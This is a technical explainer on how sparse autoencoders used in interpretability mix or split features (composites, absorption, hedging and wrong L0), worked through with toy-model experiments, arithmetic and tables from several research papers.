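Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and both are on at strength 1, so the activation is f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent per feature fires both latents at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2 and an L0 of 2. A single composite latent with decoder direction 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ can reconstruct the same activation by firing at √2 ≈ 1.41, which is the length of f₁ + f₂ by Pythagoras' theorem. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the composite lowers the L1 penalty by 29% and halves L0. With three perpendicular features, the L1 penalty is 3 for separate latents and 1.73 for a composite.

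The figure of 1.41 depends on every decoder direction having length 1. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could double the length of a latent's decoder direction and halve its activation, which would halve the latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but combining features in one latent lets them represent more features with the k latents they can use per input. If k = 2 and three features are active, an SAE with one latent for two of them together can reconstruct all three, while an SAE with a separate latent for each feature has to leave one out.

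A composite latent for f₁ and f₂ reduces the sparsity penalty only if the latents for the individual features stay inactive when it fires. An untied encoder can keep them inactive by giving each single-feature latent a negative component of the other feature. The number of latents needed depends on which combinations of features occur. Two independent features produce three combinations (f₁ alone, f₂ alone, both), so one latent per combination requires one more latent than there are features. A child feature never appears without its parent, so a parent and child produce only two combinations, and absorption needs no extra latents.

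### Absorption in a model with four features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an untied SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, always at strength 1. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four.

The researchers then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latents for features 0 and 1 showed the absorption pattern from the cosine table, while the latents for features 2 and 3 stayed clean. In the first version of the experiment, posted in October 2024, when both features were on, the latent for feature 1 (the child) fired at 1.42 and the latent for feature 0 (the parent) stayed at zero, almost exactly as the arithmetic predicts.

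A later version of the paper adds a proof that absorption lowers the loss. It considers a family of SAEs with a dial δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). With f₁ as the parent and f₂ as the child:

- the parent's latent reads f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁
- the child's latent reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁

When both features are on, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the missing δ. Reconstruction is perfect at every setting of the dial. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are on and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is on alone, the expected L1 cost is

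p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, so the cost on a joint input falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 1.41. Fixing the length doesn't rescue the correct solution, though. The cost becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

At the firing rates in the experiment, full absorption with unit-length directions reduces the expected L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. With an L1 coefficient of 0.00003, this reduction is a tiny share of the loss. But reconstruction doesn't get worse at any point on the way to full absorption, so nothing offsets this small incentive.

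Real features vary in strength, and this changes the picture somewhat. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the parent's strength and got these activations:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

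This is the partial absorption that F1 can miss. The child's latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot track the parent's strength by itself. The numbers fit a latent that always writes about 0.78 of the parent, with the parent's own latent adding the rest. A value near the bottom of the parent's usual range makes sense because the parent's latent can add to the reconstruction but cannot subtract from it. With both features at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1.49, well below the 2 it would be if each feature had its own separate latent. L0 is still 2, so a penalty that only counts active latents would not favor partial absorption.

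The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. In another variant, the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. In the October 2024 version, with an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 on joint inputs instead of the correct 1. Raising the coefficient to 0.02 stopped it from firing at all.

Absorption made reconstruction worse when the child appeared alone. Its latent fired at 0.70 and produced half of the child plus half of a parent that wasn't there, for a squared error of about 0.5. Training still favored absorption because these inputs were rare and it lowered the sparsity penalty on the common ones. A larger penalty strengthens this effect.

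The researchers also noticed that the encoder of the child's latent now contained some of the parent, which they could not explain. This may be because the latent has to fire at 0.70 for the child alone and at 1.40 for the child and parent together, so the parent has to raise the latent's activation by 0.70.

Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs and when ten features had to fit into nine dimensions, so it requires neither an L1 penalty nor perpendicular features. Chanin and colleagues later found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

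### Spare latents, and the effect of tying

An autoencoder can fuse features even when they have no hierarchy. In the December 2024 experiment, which had eight latents and four independent features, the composite latent fused two features that coincided by chance on only 4% of inputs. A composite for one such pair lowers the expected L1 penalty of 0.8 by about 0.023, or 3%.

All six pairs of features coincided equally often and there were four spare latents, so the SAE could have lowered its loss further by learning more composites. It learned only one, so training evidently doesn't find every available reduction in loss. Removing the SAE's duplicate latent would not have lowered the L1 penalty, because two copies firing at 0.5 have the same penalty as one latent firing at 1.

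A tied SAE with eight latents, trained on the same data, learned one latent for each of the four features, and the other four latents died. It also recovered the features when two of them were children of a third. Tying also worked in the four-latent absorption experiment and with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was no longer perfect in the ten-feature case.

Absorption needs latents that read one direction and write another. The parent's latent has to read f₁ − f₂ but write f₁, which a tied latent cannot do because it uses the same direction for both. Tying causes a similar problem for composites. A tied latent along 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ reads 0.71 when f₁ is on alone, and the tied SAEs in these experiments had no encoder bias to suppress it. The latent would then write 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, which includes some f₂ that isn't in the input.

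Tying doesn't always remove the incentive, however. Suppose a tied SAE has one latent along 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and another along 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. When the parent f₁ is on alone, both latents fire at 0.71 and the unwanted f₂ components cancel. When the child f₂ is on too, only the second latent fires, at 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the L1 penalty is 1.41. The correct latents have a penalty of 1 when the parent is alone and 2 when the child joins it. The rotated pair has the lower average penalty when the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's appearances. In the four-latent experiment, the child was present in 20% of them.

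Above that share, training might still end at the correct latents, because a small rotation away from them raises the loss even though a larger one lowers it. The write-up of the December experiments warns that its conclusions about tied SAEs may not hold in other toy settings. The same researchers had already seen something like absorption in tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, and they identified having fewer latents than features as one possible cause.

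### Red triangles

In February 2024, before any of these experiments, Till explained why an SAE might learn composites in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. He imagined an SAE with three latents and data with three features, where f₁ and f₂ are common and f₃ is rare. The SAE might use its latents for f₁ alone, f₂ alone and the two together, leaving f₃ without a latent.

Whether the SAE uses its third latent for a composite of f₁ and f₂ or for f₃ depends on how often each occurs. With an L1 coefficient of 0.2 and features of strength 1, a composite lowers the loss by about 0.107 each time f₁ and f₂ fire together, while a latent for f₃ lowers it by 0.81 each time f₃ fires. The composite therefore lowers the loss more overall if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as f₃. If f₁ and f₂ always fired together in the same proportions, a fourth latent would leave room for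 both the composite and f₃. But if the proportions vary, Till argued, the SAE could use the extra latent for a second composite with a different mix, and keep adding composites as it gets wider.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the problem with a latent for "red triangle" that replaces "red" and "triangle". It credits the example to a survey, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), but Anders, Neo and colleagues had already used the same pair in March 2024, when they tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

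In one experiment, each input contained exactly one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, placing the two colours in opposite directions and the two shapes at right angles to them. At almost every learning rate and penalty strength the researchers tried, SAEs trained on the compressed activations mostly learned the diagonals, which are the colour–shape pairs.

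Commenters objected that the SAE's solution was correct. When the colour and the shape always have the same strength, every activation lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the data shows that they were built from colours and shapes. Anders agreed that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features in this case.

A second variant, in which the two strengths vary independently, is harder to dismiss because the activations no longer lie on the diagonals. The L1 penalty still slightly favours the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 with the planted directions and 0.94 with the diagonals.

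In a third variant, 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the planted features more often, but not reliably. The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.63 for the planted directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The penalty is therefore lower for the correct answer, and the remaining failures seem to come from training. Till had noticed a related problem in the first variant, where many of the SAEs had not minimised their own loss. He suspected that two dimensions leave too little room to escape a poor starting point.

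Two colours and two shapes are also an extreme case, because there are as many pairs as features. Ten of each would give 20 features and 100 pairs, so each pair would be rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the planted features when the sets are large, unless particular pairs are strongly correlated. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence for composites than its title suggests, and the December result with spare latents is cleaner evidence.

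### A thousand latents for two clusters

Composites reduce the number of active latents per input. A wide SAE can also lower its loss by using many latents where two would seem to be enough. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) observed this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The name that completes such a sentence appears either first or second. Their SAEs often split this binary attribute into ten or more latents, each firing on a small group of sentences with no evident meaning in common. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting was not the whole explanation.

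To reproduce the effect, they built data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Each point is one of two centres, μ or −μ, chosen by a coin flip, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Both centres are at distance 2 from the origin. An SAE with only two latents finds the two centres over a range of penalty strengths.

They compared the best SAE of this kind with an almost random one, whose 1,000 latent directions were sampled from a scaled copy of the data. They tuned the scale for each L1 coefficient. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every L1 coefficient they tested, up to the point where the two-latent SAE hardly fired. More training data would not reverse this result, because they chose the directions without fitting them to a training set and estimated the loss on fresh samples. The SAEs they trained with many latents also ended up using many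 of those latents.

The noise explains much of this. An activation has an average squared length of 104, with 4 from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents along μ and −μ can reconstruct only the component along one line, so they leave at least 95% of the squared length unexplained. A thousand latents in varied directions can recover some of the remainder. Composites arise from a different mechanism, since they appear even in data without noise. How much the noise mechanism matters in a language model depends on how much of an activation is noise in this sense.

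*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found a related effect without noise. Its data lay on a circle, a simple example of a feature with a continuous range of directions. SAEs with more latents covered the circle with shorter arcs, one latent per arc, and had slightly lower loss. If neighbouring latents together reconstruct each point exactly, the average L1 penalty is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so no number of latents is "enough" for the circle.

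### When is a split an error?

Researchers at Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023. One of their SAEs had 512 latents, including one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one latent responded to "the" in complex analysis and another to "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that the model's true features might be finer still, and that a narrow SAE represents them more coarsely.

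Till interpreted the same observation differently. If the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, then a latent for "the" in topology is a composite, and a wider SAE has room for more composites. On this reading, splitting and fusing are the same process, because "the" splits when the SAE fuses it with each context. He proposed checking whether the direction of such a latent is roughly the sum of the directions of the features it combines.

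Later work gives his reading some support. Researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the latent has parts, but the model could also have a single feature for Einstein. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) concluded that SAEs don't produce one canonical set of units, so it is doubtful that any single width gives the correct level of detail.

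A feature that has split into finer ones can still be usable. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE in which "starts with L" had split into one latent for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. They don't consider this necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and together they recover the general concept. Splitting is more of a problem if the model itself uses the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks when the model's behaviour may depend on punctuation in general.

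Absorption is worse than either, because the general latent looks intact. A latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short" still looks correct on nearly every example a researcher is likely to check. Someone monitoring a model for deception with a latent that had the same kind of gap would not know which cases it missed. Makelov and colleagues are more cautious about the split they found in GPT-2. They point out that the binary attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations, in which case the split is not an error.

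The list of planted features in a toy model can settle such disputes only if the data contain enough information to recover it. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every red object in the data is a triangle and every triangle is red, a single "red triangle" feature describes the data as well as separate "red" and "triangle" features do. A composite counts as an error when its parts also occur separately. They did in the experiment with eight latents, where each of the two fused features appeared four times as often without the other as with it.

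## Why does an autoencoder with too few latents mix correlated features?

An SAE with fewer latents than features can't give every feature its own latent. If a feature without a latent tends to appear alongside a feature that has one, the SAE can lower its average reconstruction error by adding a little of the missing feature to its output whenever the other one fires. The latent then no longer matches a single feature, as it ideally would. Chanin and colleagues named this kind of mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike composites and absorption, which come from the pressure to be sparse.

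The same paper argues that hedging is normal in SAEs trained on language models, because even extremely wide SAEs appear to miss some features and nearly every feature probably correlates with some others.

### One latent and two features

Chanin and colleagues ran four experiments in which they trained a single latent, with an L1 penalty, on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One of these experiments produced the hedged latent in the earlier cosine table. Each feature had strength 1 when it was on. They kept f₁ on for 25% of inputs and varied how often f₂ was on with f₁ and without it.

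| Setting | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given not f₁) | What the latent learned | Did a stronger L1 penalty help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ only | No mixing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂ | Yes |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ | No |

The latent avoided mixing features only in the independent setting, where the decoder bias contained 0.2 of f₂ instead. The bias acts like a latent that is always on. A constant value of 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.04 on the 80% of inputs without f₂ and 0.64 on the 20% with it, averaging 0.16. A value of zero would average 0.20.

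In the hierarchical setting, f₂ was mixed in at about a quarter of f₁'s weight, and a stronger L1 penalty did not change this because the mixture adds no new firings.

When features are positively correlated but not in a strict hierarchy, f₂ sometimes appears without f₁. A latent whose encoder contains some f₂ can fire on those inputs too, which increases the L1 penalty. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the latent mixed f₁ and f₂, and with 0.1 it matched f₁. Chanin and colleagues add that a larger coefficient prevents mixing only if the correlation is weak enough.

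The penalty doesn't discourage mixing in the anti-correlated setting either, because a negative component in the encoder never makes the latent fire more often.

As a control, the researchers gave the SAE a second latent in the positively correlated and anti-correlated settings. The SAE then recovered both features perfectly, even at the low coefficient of 0.001 that had allowed hedging with one latent, so correlation alone doesn't cause the mixing. This result doesn't extend to the hierarchical setting, where a second latent leads to absorption.

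### Why squared error favours the mixture

The size of the mixture in the hierarchical setting follows from a short calculation. The version here is separate arithmetic, not the paper's own. It assumes a tied SAE with one latent of length 1 and no biases. Let the latent's direction w be f₁ rotated by an angle θ towards f₂:

w = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

The latent reconstructs the part of the activation that lies along w and misses the rest. The squared error is then

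- sin²θ when f₁ is on alone
- 1 − sin 2θ when both features are on

A latent that matches f₁ exactly has θ = 0, so its error is 0 on f₁ alone and 1 on the pair. Rotating it by one degree raises the error on f₁ alone by only 0.0003 but lowers the error on the pair by 0.035. For small angles, the increase is proportional to θ² and the decrease to θ, so some rotation always lowers the average error, however rare the child is.

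To find the best rotation, weight each kind of input by how often it occurs. Feature f₁ is on alone for 20% of inputs and both are on for 5%. The average squared error is E‖x‖² − wᵀMw, where M is the matrix of second moments, E[xxᵀ]. In the coordinates of f₁ and f₂, its rows are

(0.25, 0.05)

(0.05, 0.05)

The diagonal entries of M are the rates at which each feature fires, and the off-diagonal entry is the rate at which they fire together. The error is smallest when wᵀMw is largest, which for w of length 1 means w is the top eigenvector of M, the direction M stretches most. Here that eigenvector is (0.973, 0.230), which is 13 degrees from f₁. The weight on f₂ is 0.236 times the weight on f₁, close to the reported quarter.

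| | Latent matches f₁ | Best latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, f₁ alone (20% of inputs) | 0 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, both on (5% of inputs) | 1 | 0.553 |
| Average squared error | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixture lowers the average error by 24%, so longer training can't remove it.

The trained SAE also had a decoder bias, which let it subtract the averages first. Subtracting them replaces the second moments with covariances, so the rows become (0.1875, 0.0375) and (0.0375, 0.0475), and the ratio rises slightly, to 0.25.

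In an earlier version of the work, posted on a forum, Chanin and colleagues give a quadratic equation for the hierarchical case. With these firing rates, its solution weights the parent by 0.809 and the child by 0.191, again a child-to-parent ratio of 0.236. They note that the clean latent is optimal only if the child never fires.

How much of the child feature a latent mixes in depends on how often the parent appears without the child. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a tied latent as its direction moved from f₁ to f₂, for two pairs of firing rates. In both plots the minimum lay between f₁ and the equal mixture f₁ + f₂, and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 didn't move it. In one case, the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and the eigenvector calculation gives the child 0.30 of the parent's weight. In the other, those rates are swapped and the child gets 0.85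 of the parent's weight, which is close to an equal mixture. A latent for a general concept with many rare children should therefore contain less of any one child, though small contributions from many children can add up.

This argument depends on squaring the error. Chanin and colleagues also computed the average length of the error without squaring it, for a parent that was on alone for 35% of inputs and with its child for 20%. This loss was lowest at the clean parent, with a second, shallower minimum at the equal mixture. Without the square, a small rotation raises the loss on the common inputs in proportion to θ, so it no longer leaves that loss almost unchanged. However, when the parent was on with its child much more often than alone, both losses were lowest near the equal mixture.

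A theorem from work on image and text models supports the eigenvector reasoning. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tied SAE that has no biases and fewer latents than feature directions, and in which only the strongest latent fires. As the features become very rare, the best solution divides the directions into groups, one per latent, and each latent points along the top eigenvector of its group's summed second-moment matrices.

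Their theorem assumes that features fire independently, so the merging it describes does not come from correlation. When strengths are equal, directions tend to share a latent because the angle between them is small, even if they represent different concepts. This is a second way for a narrow SAE to mix features under superposition, and the experiments with perpendicular features exclude it by design.

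### Where the sign comes from

The eigenvector calculation for the tied latent relied on f₂ never firing alone. A simpler argument, which again is not from the paper, covers all four settings. If the latent's activation is fixed at 1 when f₁ is on and 0 when f₁ is off, the SAE outputs the decoder bias when f₁ is off and the bias plus the latent's decoder direction when f₁ is on.

In each case it is making a constant guess about f₂, and the guess with the lowest squared error is the average. The bias should therefore contain P(f₂ given not f₁) of f₂, while the bias and the latent together should contain P(f₂ given f₁). The latent supplies the difference:

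f₂ component = P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ given not f₁)

| Setting | f₂ in the decoder bias | f₂ in the latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first row matches the experiment exactly, and the other rows have the right signs. The table also helps explain the negative components. In the anti-correlated setting, the bias adds 0.2 of f₂ to every reconstruction. When f₁ is on, f₂ appears only 10% of the time, so the latent subtracts 0.1 to correct the excess. A negative Harry Potter component in a latent for French poetry could be the same kind of correction, and need not mean that the model represents an opposite of Harry Potter.

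The sizes are less reliable than the signs because a real latent's activation isn't fixed. In the hierarchical setting, the activation can rise when f₂ joins f₁, which is why the eigenvector gives 0.236 instead of 0.2. The gap is wider for positive correlation. Chanin and colleagues describe the f₂ component there as only slightly smaller than in the hierarchical case, whereas the fixed-activation formula halves it. Most of the gap closes if the latent can also respond when f₂ fires alone. The covariance calculation then gives a ratio of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the hierarchy.

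A latent that fires when f₂ appears without f₁ is also a worse detector of f₁. If it fires on every input that contains either feature, 7.5% of inputs are false positives, and its precision for f₁ falls to 0.77. A stronger L1 penalty discourages this extra firing. But the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why the mixture disappeared at an L1 coefficient of 0.1. Even a latent that fires only with f₁ should add about 0.1 of f₂ to the reconstruction, since this lowers the error and requires almost no extra activation.

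### More features than latents

With one latent, the SAE cannot represent features in separate latents. The December 2024 experiments on broken latents tested less extreme cases, starting with a single latent and four features. The parent feature fired on 30% of inputs, each of its two children fired on 40% of those inputs, and a fourth feature fired independently on 20% of all inputs. The latent mixed the parent with both children and left out the independent feature. The tied and untied SAEs learned nearly identical directions. By the covariance calculation, each child's weight in the latent should be about half the parent's.

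Those researchers then gave a tied SAE five latents for 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Firing probability rose linearly with the feature's index, up to 0.3 for feature 19, while magnitude fell from 20 for feature 0 to 1 for feature 19. Dropping a feature adds roughly its firing probability times its squared magnitude to the SAE's reconstruction loss. The five features that would add the most were features 4 to 8, because earlier features fire less often and later ones have smaller magnitudes.

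When all 20 features were independent, the SAE recovered exactly those five, and so did an untied SAE. Having too few latents therefore doesn't cause mixing if the features are uncorrelated and their directions don't overlap. The SAE uses its latents for the features that reduce error the most and ignores the rest.

Next, the researchers made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did and sometimes alone. Feature 12 did not get its own latent because a separate latent would have reduced the loss too little. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on a portion of it, and each also acquired a negative component of the other's feature. The negative components probably arise because features 5 and 7 sometimes fire together. The two latents would then add too much of feature 12 to the reconstruction, and the negative components reduce both activations.

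The negative weights also keep the two latents perpendicular. Suppose each latent contains its own feature at weight 1, feature 12 at weight α and the other latent's feature at weight −β. The dot product of the two latents is α² − 2β, which is zero when β is half of α². The latents in the experiment were perpendicular, so adding a loss term that pushes latents apart wouldn't have removed this mixture.

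Making feature 6 the parent instead changed which features the SAE represented. Dropping feature 6 would have increased the loss the most, and it had its own latent in the independent case. Once it had to fire with features 5 and 7, the SAE used only two latents for mixtures of the three features, which left one for feature 3.

An eigenvalue calculation suggests why. If the firing probabilities rise in steps of 0.015, the covariance matrix of features 5, 6 and 7 has eigenvalues of about 52, 18 and 6. These are the amounts of squared error that the first, second and third well-chosen directions would remove. A third latent for the group would save about 6, while a latent for feature 3 saves about 16. The calculation ignores the ReLU, so it is only a rough guide, but the margin is large. Because the three features are correlated, the SAE could cover them fairly well with two latents, though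 neither latent cleanly matched any of them. The same three features mixed when the researchers represented all 20 features in 19 dimensions, with some added noise from superposition.

Hedging could also explain the absorption-like pattern in tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. A tied latent can read and write the same mixture of features, so tying does not prevent hedging when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features. It seems nearly certain that those SAEs did.

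Features can mix without a strict hierarchy in larger models too. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with five latents on 20 features with random correlations. Five of the features fired on about 25% of inputs and were uncorrelated with one another, and the other 15 fired on about 10%. The latents mainly tracked the five common features, but components of all the others leaked into both the encoder and the decoder. When they raised the rarer features' firing rate to 15%, the leaked components became much larger. Even in this mild case, each latent mixed many features at once, which would look more like noise than like a second concept.

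### Hedging and absorption compared

A parent and child can produce either fault, depending on whether the child has its own latent.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Which features have latents | The parent but not the child | Both |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Same mixture in both | Different faults in each |
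| Child's component in the parent's encoder | Positive | Negative |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | Hierarchy, or close to it |

An SAE can also mix features when it may fire too few latents per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as related to hedging, because in both cases the SAE uses correlations between features to make up for a shortage of latents.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. An SAE too narrow to hold anything but parent features avoids absorption, since a child without a latent can't absorb anything, but it hedges, because the parent's latent takes in part of the child. This is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents behave like a very narrow SAE. In the hierarchical setting with two features, an untied SAE hedges with one latent and absorbs with two. On language models, Chanin and colleagues found much less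 hedging in wider SAEs, but some remained at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. A single SAE can show both faults, with absorption among the features that have latents and hedging towards those that don't.

Because of this difference in symmetry, adding a latent for the child feature should distinguish hedging from absorption. Under hedging, the parent's decoder direction contains some of the child's direction, which the new latent should remove. Under absorption, the parent's decoder direction is already correct, so the new latent should change only the parent's encoder.

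## What happens when too few or too many latents fire at once?

An SAE can have one latent per feature and still mix features if its L0, the number of latents that fire per input, is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the width correct and varied only L0. They found that in toy models, the wrong L0 changes the directions of the latents. Researchers had mostly treated L0 as a free choice, assuming that a lower value would make reconstruction worse but leave the latents pointing in the right directions.

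### Five features and a small shortage

The smallest experiment uses the five-feature model introduced earlier, whose true L0 is 2. Feature f₀ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it spreads the firings over a whole batch. An SAE with the correct directions then has to leave out about one active feature in ten. They started training from the correct solution, so any mixing had to come from the loss. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of f₀ was negative.

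They also varied the correlation between −0.5 and 0.5, the full range possible when one feature correlates equally with four others that are uncorrelated with each other. Zero correlation produced no mixing, while stronger correlations produced more mixing, with the same sign as the correlation.

Mixing also increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, a shortage of just over 15%, the latents barely resembled the features. When the feature directions overlapped slightly, an L0 of 1.8 already damaged the SAE too much to analyse, but at 1.9 the same pattern appeared with some noise.

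A feature in a language model may correlate with many others, so a latent could pick up a small positive or negative part of each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this mixing helps explain the disappointing results of steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The added direction might combine features that never occur together, such as dog, cat, bird and fish in a single word.

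### Fifty features

A larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Their firing probabilities decrease in even steps from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but these probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the sampling procedure may make features fire slightly more often than intended. The stated L0 is also about 11% higher than the sum for the first 25 features (7.6 against 6.8).

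They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| SAE's L0 | What the SAE learned |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and the latents for common features are the most damaged |
| 11 | Every latent matches its feature |
| 18 | Many latents match their features, but others mix several |

The damage at an L0 of 18 has a different cause from the damage at 5. When an SAE can fire more latents than there are active features, many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish between them. For example, if two latents have decoder directions f₁ − 0.2f₂ and f₂ − 0.2f₁, the SAE can exactly reconstruct f₁ on its own at strength 1 by firing the first latent at 1.04 and the second at 0.21. An ordinary encoder can compute both values. This uses two latents where one would be enough, but that doesn't worsen the reconstruction if the SAE can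 fire more latents than it needs.

When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary is still among the best solutions, though training may not reach it. When L0 is too low, other solutions are better, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. This probably explains why many latents survive at an L0 of 18 and none survive at 5.

However, a related model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5 suggests that the effects of a high L0 aren't always so mild. An SAE with an L0 of 6 had slightly damaged latents, and at an L0 of 8 most of them were broken. At an L0 of 4, the SAE had no separate latent for f₀, which correlated with all the other features, and mixed it into the latents for all the other features.

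### Why sparsity–reconstruction plots mislead

To confirm that the loss itself favours mixing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the ground-truth SAE for the 50-feature model, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE.

The ground-truth SAE's error comes from the features it leaves out, about six per input, because 11 are active on average and only five latents fire. Features have a strength of about 1, but BatchTopK drops the weakest, so each omission adds roughly 0.8 to the error, for a total of about 4.8. The trained SAE has a lower error because each latent that fires also adds a little of the features that tend to occur with its own.

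The comparison somewhat favors the trained SAE, because it has a decoder bias that can add a constant estimate of whatever its latents leave out, and the ground-truth SAE has no such bias. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, adding the best constant would lower the ground-truth SAE's error from 4.88 to about 4.1. Most of the gap to the trained SAE's 2.73 would remain, probably because of mixing.

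Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually include a sparsity–reconstruction plot, which shows each design's explained variance or squared error against L0. The design that reconstructs better at a given L0 looks better. In the 50-feature model, the trained SAEs reconstruct better than the ground-truth SAE whenever L0 is below 11. At those L0 values, a training method that recovered every feature perfectly would therefore score worse on the plot than one that mixed them.

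In the most extreme cases, at an L0 of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the ground-truth SAE, although their latents barely resembled any feature. The missing bias matters more at such low L0. At an L0 of 1, a single correct latent removes only about 1.6 of an input's average squared length of 11, while a constant guess alone would remove nearly 3. Part of the gap may therefore come from the bias rather than from mixing.

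The plots also fail above the true L0, for a different reason. Many dictionaries that mix features then reconstruct everything, as the ground-truth SAE does, so the curves can't distinguish them from it.

Researchers have found the same weakness even when L0 isn't too low. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct L0, and the SAEs still had high explained variance but recovered few features. They note that this is expected from older work on dictionary learning, where finding the true dictionary is computationally hard and the solution may not be unique. *Hiding Data Helps* (2023) proves a related result for sparse coding with a fixed limit on the number of active elements. If the data are noisy and the dictionary has enough surplus elements, the extra elements fit the noise, so the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can be far from the true one, even if the signal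 is made stronger.

Reconstruction error is still informative. A correct SAE at the true L0 reconstructs the 50-feature data almost perfectly, so a large error there would be a sign of trouble. The critique applies to ranking designs by their error at an arbitrary L0. How much harm this practice has done depends on how often the chosen L0 is too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from sweeps over L0 in language models that it usually is.

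### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE can get permanently stuck in a poor solution if its L0 is too low, even temporarily. They recommend starting with L0 too high and lowering it slowly.

In a single run of the 20-feature model, k fell gradually from 10 to 2. While k was above the true L0 of 5, the latents for rare features were the most damaged. When k reached 5, the SAE had learned every feature correctly. As k fell further, f₀ began to spread into other latents, and the latents for common features were damaged first.

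An SAE's failure to recover after L0 has been too low is a separate problem from the mixing itself. Once L0 is correct, the right dictionary has almost no error, so returning to it would reduce the SAE's error. But small changes to a badly mixed dictionary may all increase the error, which would leave training stuck. This also makes it harder to tune L0 automatically, because lowering it too far can do lasting harm.

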